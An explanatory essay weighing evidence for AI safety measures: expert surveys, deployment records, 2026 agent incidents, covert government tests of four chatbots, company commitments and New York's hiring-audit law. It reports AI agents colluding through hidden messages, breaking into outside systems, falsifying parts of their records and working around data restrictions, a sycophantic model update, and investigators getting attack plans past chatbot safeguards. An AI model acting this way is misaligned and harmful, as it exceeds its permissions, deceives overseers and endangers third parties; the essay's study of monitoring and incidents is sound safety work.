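$$\frac{1.25 - 0.4}{1.25 - 0.3} = \frac{0.85}{0.95} \approx 89\%$$

So the experts believed the two kinds of measure together would remove about 89% of the risk that AI had added, which is 68% of the total risk. If the scenario continued unchanged, the measures would prevent about one such epidemic every 120 years.

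The 89% is sensitive to small changes in the forecasts, and would have been 79% if the last median had been 0.5% instead of 0.4%. The experts gave the starting figure of 0.3% without assuming anything about AI, so it already includes some chance that AI will help people make viruses and is not the risk in a world without AI. The 89% also applies to the whole package, so it doesn't show what the developers' safeguards would achieve if anyone could still order dangerous DNA, or what screening would achieve if anyone could download an unguarded model.

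Comparing experts' median estimates of a risk with and without a measure can also mislead. Suppose three experts put a risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and only the middle one thinks a measure would help, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The median estimate then halves, although two of the three experts believe the measure does nothing. To find out what a typical expert believes, researchers should calculate the reduction for each expert before taking the median.

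Means have a different weakness, since a few high answers pull them up. In the same invented example, the median is 1% and the mean 3.7%. The Delphi study's probabilities look much more alarming than a 0.3% risk of an epidemic partly because it reported means, covered five years instead of one, and counted financial and political disasters as well as deaths. Much of the gap between the two studies comes from their questions rather than from disagreement among experts about AI.

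### How far safety researchers agree on specifics

Near-universal agreement on broad practices can disappear when people have to choose between specific projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured agreement on AI safety research proposals, because they needed reliable human judgements to test whether AI models can judge such proposals.

Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in groups of three. Four researchers read each group, and each scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

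The researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, when chance would give 50%, so discussion did not produce general agreement. It did seem to help where a researcher reported strong confidence. Agreement on those judgements was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but they made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. Baig and colleagues built their final test from confident judgements in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that researchers agree on those 92 pairs 77% of the time, while the best AI model they tested matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time.

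An ordinary Delphi study does not check the panel's judgement against people who were not part of the discussion, which would be a good safeguard. When all participants see the same answers and reasons, their views may converge because they have learned something or because they are following the crowd, and the final scores look the same either way. Organisers could find out which by splitting the panel into groups that never see each other's answers and checking whether the groups' views move in the same direction.

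The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time would probably have helped in these cases, since the schedule allowed about six minutes to read each proposal. In another 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Experiments could settle many of these disagreements, but not the 21% in which the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality.

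This was a small group from two organisations, and choosing between proposals that had already passed several rounds of selection is harder than telling a good idea from a bad one. The group was also judging research proposals rather than safety measures. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the 98% support for outside audits in 2023. If researchers had asked those experts which of two audit schemes would catch a larger number of dangerous models, they might have split evenly.

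### What agreement is worth

If most experts agree that a measure works, that is evidence that it does. The strength of the evidence depends on who was asked and how they formed their opinions.

Experts who didn't answer these surveys may hold different views from those who did. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts to their 2024 survey and received complete answers from 76. Of these, 69 people (91%) agreed that incident reporting would reduce one of the risks. The true share among everyone invited would be 23% if all those who didn't answer disagreed, and 98% if they all agreed. Missing answers matter less in the 2023 survey, where the 98% agreement came from 50 of the 92 people invited. Even if every expert who didn't answer disagreed, 54% of those invited would still agree. These are extreme assumptions, and the truth is surely somewhere in between, but people who worry about AI are probably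 more willing to spend an hour on a survey about its risks. People from industry made up 17.2% of those invited to the 2024 survey but only 7.9% of those who answered, or six people.

The invitation list can have a larger effect. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably favoured experts they knew, and suggest that later surveys include people from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves through a public form, and note that these volunteers may be more concerned than other experts. The kind of expertise organisers look for also matters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, describes a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists in the subject did.

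Another problem is that experts read the same papers, attend the same conferences and hear the same arguments, so their mistakes will often be the same. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$, then the average of $n$ experts is only as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

experts whose errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, which is an assumption and not a measurement, 76 experts are worth 3.2 independent ones and 272 are worth 3.3. Beyond a few dozen people, inviting more of the same kind adds almost nothing, and it would be better to look for people who learned about the subject in a different way. Surveys can share sources as well. Uuk and colleagues cite work by Schuett and colleagues as a source for about half of their 27 measures, so the later survey does not independently confirm that these are the right measures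 to ask about.

Finally, most of these experts have never found out whether their past judgements were right. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and can correct their habits over the years. Someone who said in 2023 that risk assessments prevent disasters can't check in the same way, because nobody can observe the disasters that would have happened without them. Superforecasters have had feedback, but mostly on short-term questions about politics. There is some evidence that their skill carries over to other subjects. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that superforecasters predicted the results of the Active Site trial more accurately than virologists did. But predicting the results of an eight-week trial is very different from predicting how a law will affect the risk of a rare catastrophe.

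### When there is nothing else to go on

The best reply to these objections is that judgement is the only evidence for measures nobody has tried. A government considering compulsory screening of DNA orders can't wait to compare the number of epidemics with and without it. If it ignores the experts, it will rely on the judgement of its own officials, which is probably less informed and not written down. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes this position on forecasts of biological catastrophe from a tournament of 170 superforecasters and specialists. It acknowledges that the two groups disagreed substantially and that the forecasts may be wrong, but treats them as the best anyone can feasibly produce. It argues that critics should have to explain why these forecasts should not be the default.

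This is persuasive for a law or an international agreement that does not exist yet, but much less so for many of the measures in these surveys. Researchers can attack a filter and count the failures, so the share of experts who think filters work adds little to what the tests have found. When experts argue by analogy, as they did from aviation to incident reporting, aviation's own record is better evidence, and the survey is useful mainly as a guide to that record.

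The reply also doesn't justify vague questions. Researchers could describe one measure in detail, ask how much it would reduce a defined harm if carried out as well as companies usually manage, and ask about its cost separately. They could add questions whose answers will be known within months, such as how many hours the UK AI Security Institute will need to break the next leading model. Doing well on those would be some reason to give an expert's other answers more weight, though it would not prove the expert right about catastrophes.

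## Records from AI systems in use

After release, developers and outsiders can record how well a safety measure works with real users, which comes closer to measuring its effectiveness than any laboratory test. Developers grade samples of conversations and count the accounts they ban. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found in its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that commercial developers monitor how people use their models and that one of them bars users who break its rules. Developers also disclose some serious incidents, in some places because the law requires it. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather cases, mostly from the press. Outsiders can also pose as ordinary customers and test a product without telling its maker.

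### Reports and true failures

Most of these records are counts of failures that somebody noticed. They leave out the failures that nobody noticed and the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Suppose that people use a system $N$ times, that each use leads to a failure with probability $p$, and that somebody detects and records a failure with probability $d$. The expected number of reports is

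$$R = N \times p \times d$$

A safety measure is supposed to lower $p$, but $R$ also changes whenever $N$ or $d$ does.

A company's reported failures can rise even as its actual failures fall. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 10 million tasks in a year and cause 1,000 serious failures. Its monitoring catches 10% of them, so it reports 100. The company then trains the agents better and improves its monitoring. The next year, the agents carry out another 10 million tasks and cause 500 serious failures. The monitoring catches 40% of them, so the company reports 200. A regulator who punished the company for the increase would give it a reason to monitor its agents less closely.

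A lack of reports can be just as misleading. Clinicians in the US veterans' health service use AI chatbots, but the service had no AI-specific way to report errors, according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The inspector general's report that the article covers, VA OIG (2026), adds that the service does not centrally evaluate the prompts clinicians use. The records might therefore look much the same whether the chatbots had contributed to many medical mistakes or none.

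A failure usually reaches a public incident database only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and makes it public. A bizarre answer from a famous chatbot is more likely to be recorded than a wrong dose in a hospital. The databases help show what kinds of failure are possible, but they are a poor guide to whether failures are becoming more common. Counts of banned accounts have a further weakness, because someone who loses one account may open another.

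Researchers can estimate $d$ by planting known failures and checking how many the monitoring catches, much as AuditBench did with hidden flaws. They can also compare two independent searches of the same records. If one search finds $a$ failures, the other finds $b$, and $m$ of them are the same, the total is roughly

$$\frac{a \times b}{m}$$

If user complaints reveal 60 failures and an audit finds 50, with 15 in common, there were probably about 200 in total, although the company knows of only 95. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same failures.

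### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

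The model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests before release measured flattery. The safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. In a small comparison with real users (an A/B test), people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model before release felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' reactions were positive, and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

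The comparison with users failed because it measured their approval. People can enjoy being flattered, so approval was a poor guide to whether the model was good for them. OpenAI suspects that relying on approval also helped to cause the problem, because it had started rewarding the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up.

Real use exposed the failure quickly. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. But flattery is easy to see and affected many conversations, so a less visible failure that harmed one user in 100,000 could have gone on for much longer.

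OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on doubts like these, even when user comparisons look good. This seems sensible, but one case doesn't show how well testers' doubts predict problems. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If some testers felt uneasy about all five, their unease couldn't have helped identify which one would go wrong. Estimating how well doubts predict problems requires a record of testers' doubts about every update, including the updates that turned out well.

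### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again, this time to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that poor answers fell by 65% to 80%. OpenAI counted an answer as poor if it did not fully comply with the company's written guides to such conversations. Outside clinicians had reviewed the guides.

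The company estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that April's 500 million weekly users, those rates would amount to 750,000 and 350,000 people.

These conversations are hard to detect because they are so rare. About one message in 10,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Consider the effect on a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of such messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only 8% of the flagged messages would show such signs. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that small differences in method can have a large effect on its numbers.

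OpenAI estimated how much answers had improved in real traffic, asked clinicians to compare answers in difficult conversations, and had an automated system grade more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject. The last column of the table shows the fall in poor answers, calculated from the automated scores.

| Subject | Real traffic, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated grading, compared with the previous GPT-5 |
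|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 42% | 94% |

All three methods showed an improvement on every subject, which is good evidence that the answers changed in the direction OpenAI wanted. The size of the improvement is less certain. The clinicians found the smallest improvement, even though they compared the new model with the oldest one. The August version may have been worse than GPT-4o at these conversations, or the clinicians may have been harder to satisfy than the automated graders.

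The automated tests probably favour the new model. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The tests therefore concentrate on the old models' weaknesses and could easily miss any new weaknesses. OpenAI says that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

Clinicians judging whether an answer was acceptable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. A common correction is

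$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If clinicians rate half of all answers as poor, they will agree by chance 50% of the time, and an observed agreement of 74% gives a $\kappa$ of 0.48. If they rate only a fifth as poor, chance agreement is 68% and $\kappa$ falls to 0.19. Either way, an automated score of 92% does not mean that any given clinician would approve of 92% of the answers.

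None of these figures measures what happened to the users. Better answers are a plausible surrogate for fewer suicides and less suffering, but nobody has shown how closely the two are related. OpenAI could learn more by giving an update like this to a randomly chosen half of its users first and comparing the two groups' later conversations. It is easier to check whether other users get worse answers. When OpenAI later tested safety summaries, part of its work on recognising risks that emerge over time, it found that everyday answers remained broadly comparable and that users had no meaningful preference.

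### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 developers disclosed cases of AI agents taking unauthorised actions. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The total depends on how hard OpenAI looked and what it decided to count, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's agents are safer than another company's. Accounts of individual incidents are more useful because they include which safeguards were running and how the failure was discovered.

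| Incident | Safeguards in place | How it came to light | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July | A restricted test environment, without the safeguards used in public products or monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and an OpenAI security alert later led to the cause | 5 days until the disclosure, 8 until the alert |
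| Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, from April onwards | Safety training, without the filters and monitoring used in public products | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to another outside system in January | No cyber safeguards of the kind used in public products | Anthropic found records that its first search had missed | About seven months |

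OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were meant to work separately first left messages for one another on 12 May. An internal team noticed such messages and forbidden internet access later that month. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security investigation and repaired the affected system, but the leaders of the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents broke into Hugging Face a few days later. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. The internal team had seen evidence of the problem within about two weeks, so better detection alone might not have prevented the break-in.

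Afterwards, OpenAI tested the safeguards that had been missing. It concluded that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than 100-fold. Both results are encouraging, but they are evidence of efficacy under test conditions. The monitoring result also benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. The monitor's future value also depends on how it handles unfamiliar behaviour and how many false alarms staff have to deal with.

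OpenAI also let outsiders examine the incident. Two researchers from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them more than a thousand complete records of agents' work and did not pay them. In the version published by Redwood Research, they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack.

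Whether this is a high rate depends on which agents are counted. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, which suggests that agents in contact with other misbehaving agents are likely to follow them. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 were only a few per cent of the total. This lower figure is a better guide to how often agents given these tasks attack somebody.

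The inquiry did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so it cannot explain the delay. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators said they had noted any omission that was important to their conclusions. Even the complete records were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those the investigators checked. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search training data for similar cases, so that they can find out how often such behaviour occurs.

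Anthropic found three incidents of its own by searching old records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

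Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. A public database that relied on victims' reports would have missed those two cases, which came to light only because Anthropic looked for them.

The first search missed some test runs with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing records for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million records, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

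Finding all four known incidents is only limited evidence that the search misses few others. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time ($0.5^4$). Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the wider search, which may have made them easier to find than unfamiliar kinds of incident. The search covered an impressive number of records, but that number is a poor guide to the chance of missing an incident.

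The rate was much higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Differences in the tasks, access and models probably explain much of the gap between this rate and one in 23,500, so neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour.

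Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes further cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a software flaw and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The data restrictions were a kind of safeguard, but they did not stop the model. Anthropic identified the cases itself and judged that they had minimal impact.

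Harmless cases can still reveal slow detection. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia, where it was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it. That delay would have been far too long if the tip had led to an arrest.

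### Safeguards missing from internal use

In the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the models lacked safeguards that the companies use in public products. Developers often switch off such safeguards to find out what a model can do without them. That is reasonable only if the test environment keeps the model away from real systems.

Researchers at the think tank GovAI believe the problem is wider. Alan Chan, a research fellow there, told reporters that companies have often not applied safeguards to models they use internally, and that these models may not have had much safety testing either (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He added that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how the companies themselves have used the model.

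Even a company that had invested in monitoring left gaps in it. OpenAI says that before the Hugging Face incident it monitored the written reasoning in many of its advanced training runs and from a significant majority of its internal programming agents. It did not monitor the tests that led to the break-in. This is a failure at the second link in the chain from measure to harm, and it matters most when the riskiest work goes unmonitored.

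These incidents are therefore poor evidence about how well the safeguards in public products work. Anthropic says its own safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its first three incidents. That may well be true, but the incidents did not test it.

Both companies have since extended their monitoring. OpenAI now requires it for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has introduced a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also searched recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its standard test environment to reach forbidden outside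 systems. It did find faulty setups that models had made use of, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

These changes should raise $d$, the share of failures that somebody detects. If the companies disclose more incidents in 2027 than in 2026, better monitoring may be part of the reason.

### The covert tests of four chatbots

A covert test avoids some of these problems because the testers know how many attempts they made. The developer cannot prepare for it, and the model may be less likely to recognise it as a test. The Government Accountability Office ran four such tests on publicly available products in spring 2026 and released the results in November as *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

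The office chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were the most used platforms, and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios (Bot Mutiny, *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans*, 2026). Two tests were about a bomb intended to cause mass casualties, and two were about an attack on the electricity grid. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They planned to stop testing a platform if it had not produced a potentially feasible result after 24 working hours (Brinsa, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, 2026).

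Safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators still needed less than 12 hours per platform to obtain information that the office judged could feasibly be used in an attack. They checked this information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, but the office could not verify every step for reasons of safety and time. This check was unusually thorough, because most laboratory tests of safeguards do not examine whether the model's answers would be useful.

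Four successes are enough to refute any claim that these safeguards reliably stop a persistent user, and they show that more than one company had the weakness. But four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often such attempts succeed. If every attempt had the same probability $p$ of success, the chance of four successes out of four would be $p^4$. This is 5% when $p$ is 0.47, so the result is compatible with a success rate of just under half. Each platform was tested only once, and a single success is compatible with a rate as low as 5%.

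Readers also cannot use the tests to rank the companies. The office published its results under the letters A to D, and a platform that produced a plan for one scenario might have done better or worse on the other.

The four tests also don't show how much the chatbots add to the danger. The office notes that the platforms turned existing information into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring the time saved would require a comparison group doing the same task without a chatbot, as in the Active Site trial. The tests don't measure how many people would try to carry out such plans, or how many of them the police would stop.

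ChatGPT's result is disputed, and it depends heavily on whether individual answers or whole tests are counted. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of the chatbot's answers to the investigators and concluded that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. The office counted the test as a whole, and the investigators got what they wanted in the one test it ran on ChatGPT. The result of the whole conversation is a better measure of the risk of an attack, because a malicious user can keep asking.

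The companies have changed their products since the spring and generally say they will keep improving safety. The office could repeat the tests on the current versions to check for improvement, using the same scenarios and time limit but many more attempts per platform.

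## Experience with laws and voluntary commitments

Incident records and covert tests show how AI products behave, but rarely whether a law or a company's promise made any difference. To find that out, researchers must separately establish whether a government or company adopted the rule, whether the people it covers followed it, and whether harm fell as a result. Research on AI policy provides a fair amount of evidence about adoption, some about compliance, and almost none about harm.

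### Many measures, few estimates of effect

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from binding laws to codes of ethics and technical standards. In July 2026 it concluded that evidence of their real-world effectiveness "remains thin". Some have no means of measurement, and others measure only what goes into a policy, not its results. The panel planned a separate brief on how to evaluate these instruments.

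By contrast, there are many proposals. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted nearly all of them into 23 groups. Its database gives each measure's name and description, but no estimate of its effect. The paper defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, so every entry counts as effective by definition, although nobody checked whether it is.

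Testing and auditing is the largest group, with 127 entries, followed by risk management with 125. An earlier account of the same project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), warns that a measure's popularity in these documents doesn't necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations use it. Many entries also don't specify which risk they address, so researchers can't test them until somebody decides what harm they should reduce. Even adoption is hard to count because the terms are vague. "Risk management", for example, covers so many activities that a company could do almost any of them and claim to practise it.

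### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included having their models red-teamed, protecting model weights from theft and developing ways to mark AI-made audio and images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how far the companies had kept these commitments.

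The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If each awarded a point 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half the scores by chance, which gives a $\kappa$ of 0.51. This is only moderate agreement for yes-or-no questions about public documents, and much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. For example, Meta got the point for the promise to protect children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual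 exploitation.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise, because companies got no point if the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which is higher than the individual scores it describes would allow.) Some of the 11 may protect their weights well but not disclose how, since the details could help thieves.

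High scores can mislead too. Marking AI-made audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that don't make such models got the full score. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they have a commercial reason to do that anyway.

Even perfect compliance would therefore not show that the commitments had changed anything. Their effect depends on $Y_0$, here what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score partly reflects the kind of company that signs early.

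It would help to score the companies on the same indicators for early 2023, before any had signed. Wang and colleagues also recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether they are doing anything they would not have done otherwise.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

Safety frameworks are usually more specific than the White House commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published a framework, so at least eight of the 20 have not.

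A framework can reduce risk only if it makes a company do something it would not have done anyway. The clearest case is a promise to pause development when a model becomes too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises. (This is the review behind a public radio item carried by NPR Illinois, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).)

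Compliance is hard to measure when a company can rewrite a promise before breaking it and still count as compliant. Suppose a framework requires a pause once a model can do a specified dangerous task. Because its next model is about to reach that point, the company changes the rule to require a pause only if its competitors pause too. An auditor who compares the company's conduct with its current framework will find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the auditor would have to compare that conduct with the original framework and note how close the company's models were to the limit when it changed the rule.

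In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that AI companies' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for new models would not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Their argument deserves more weight than an explanation made afterwards because they made it two years ahead. Their prediction has come only partly true, though, since companies have weakened particular promises but have also published fuller frameworks.

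Nobody knows whether the weaker promises have made people less safe. If one company pauses and its competitors carry on, its users may switch to their models, and the danger may stay much the same. This is the best argument for pausing only if competitors do too. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that all of these statements depend on several companies in several countries stopping at once, on terms that outsiders can verify. No company has committed to pausing first, and if each waits for the others, there will be no pause.

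The index also includes grades that seven reviewers gave nine companies based on 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The four companies that also appear in the White House study rank in the same order there, except that OpenAI is slightly ahead of Anthropic. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both studies rely heavily on what companies disclose, so they could share the same errors.

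These grades are reviewers' judgements of company practices and don't measure harm. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims, and that it is hard to tell bad practice from bad disclosure. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't work out how closely the reviewers agreed, although they can for the White House study.

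Some indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute or sharing its aims, for example by answering its survey or endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several reviewers are seriously worried about advanced AI. This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new frameworks.

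Mistral, the only company whose reply appeared in the Axios article, objected that the index penalises open-weight models even though their users can build in the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about safeguards, although users can also leave them out. It is a weaker answer to the reviewers' recommendation that Mistral publish a full safety framework, which a company can do whether or not its models are open.

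Public ratings may make companies safer. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and pointed out that more than half had answered it after showing little interest at first. But Tegmark is not a neutral judge of the survey's effects, and answering a survey does not by itself make a model safer.

### New York City's audit law

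The best-documented legal duty to audit AI is in hiring. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to assess job applicants have had to get the tools independently audited for racial and sex bias every year since July 2023. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early check on whether employers were publishing audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students acting as job seekers searched 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and contacting employers, the researchers had found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

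We can't tell from these figures how many employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. The law may therefore apply to only one of two employers that use identical software. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said that the law did not apply to them.

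Of the 391 employers, 18 published an audit, but it is unknown how many the law covered. The share of covered employers that published one could be anywhere from 5%, if the law covered all 391, to 100%, if it covered only those 18. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that published no audit broke the law or was exempt. The paper's term for this is "null compliance".

Some employers may have responded to the law by dropping the tools. One told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had avoided them even without enforcement. In these cases, the law changed employers' behavior without producing an audit. Whether it also reduced discrimination depends on how biased the people now doing the work are, and employers don't have to disclose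 that.

The audits that employers publish probably look better than those they keep to themselves. Auditors report an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that it selects}}$$

If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, if not most, tools on the market fell below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The students' search also missed one unfavourable audit because the employer had taken it down.

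The law gives employers a reason to hide bad results. It does not forbid biased tools, so an employer with a poor ratio breaks the law only by not publishing the ratio. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing the ratio could help applicants or federal regulators win a much larger case under other laws.

Even honest publication might not help applicants much. The law is meant to let them read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would push employers towards fairer ones. But the students often failed to find any audits in half an hour, and none of those they did find explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Metaxa and colleagues (2025) later collected all the public audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total, and reported extensive difficulties in finding them and extracting the information.

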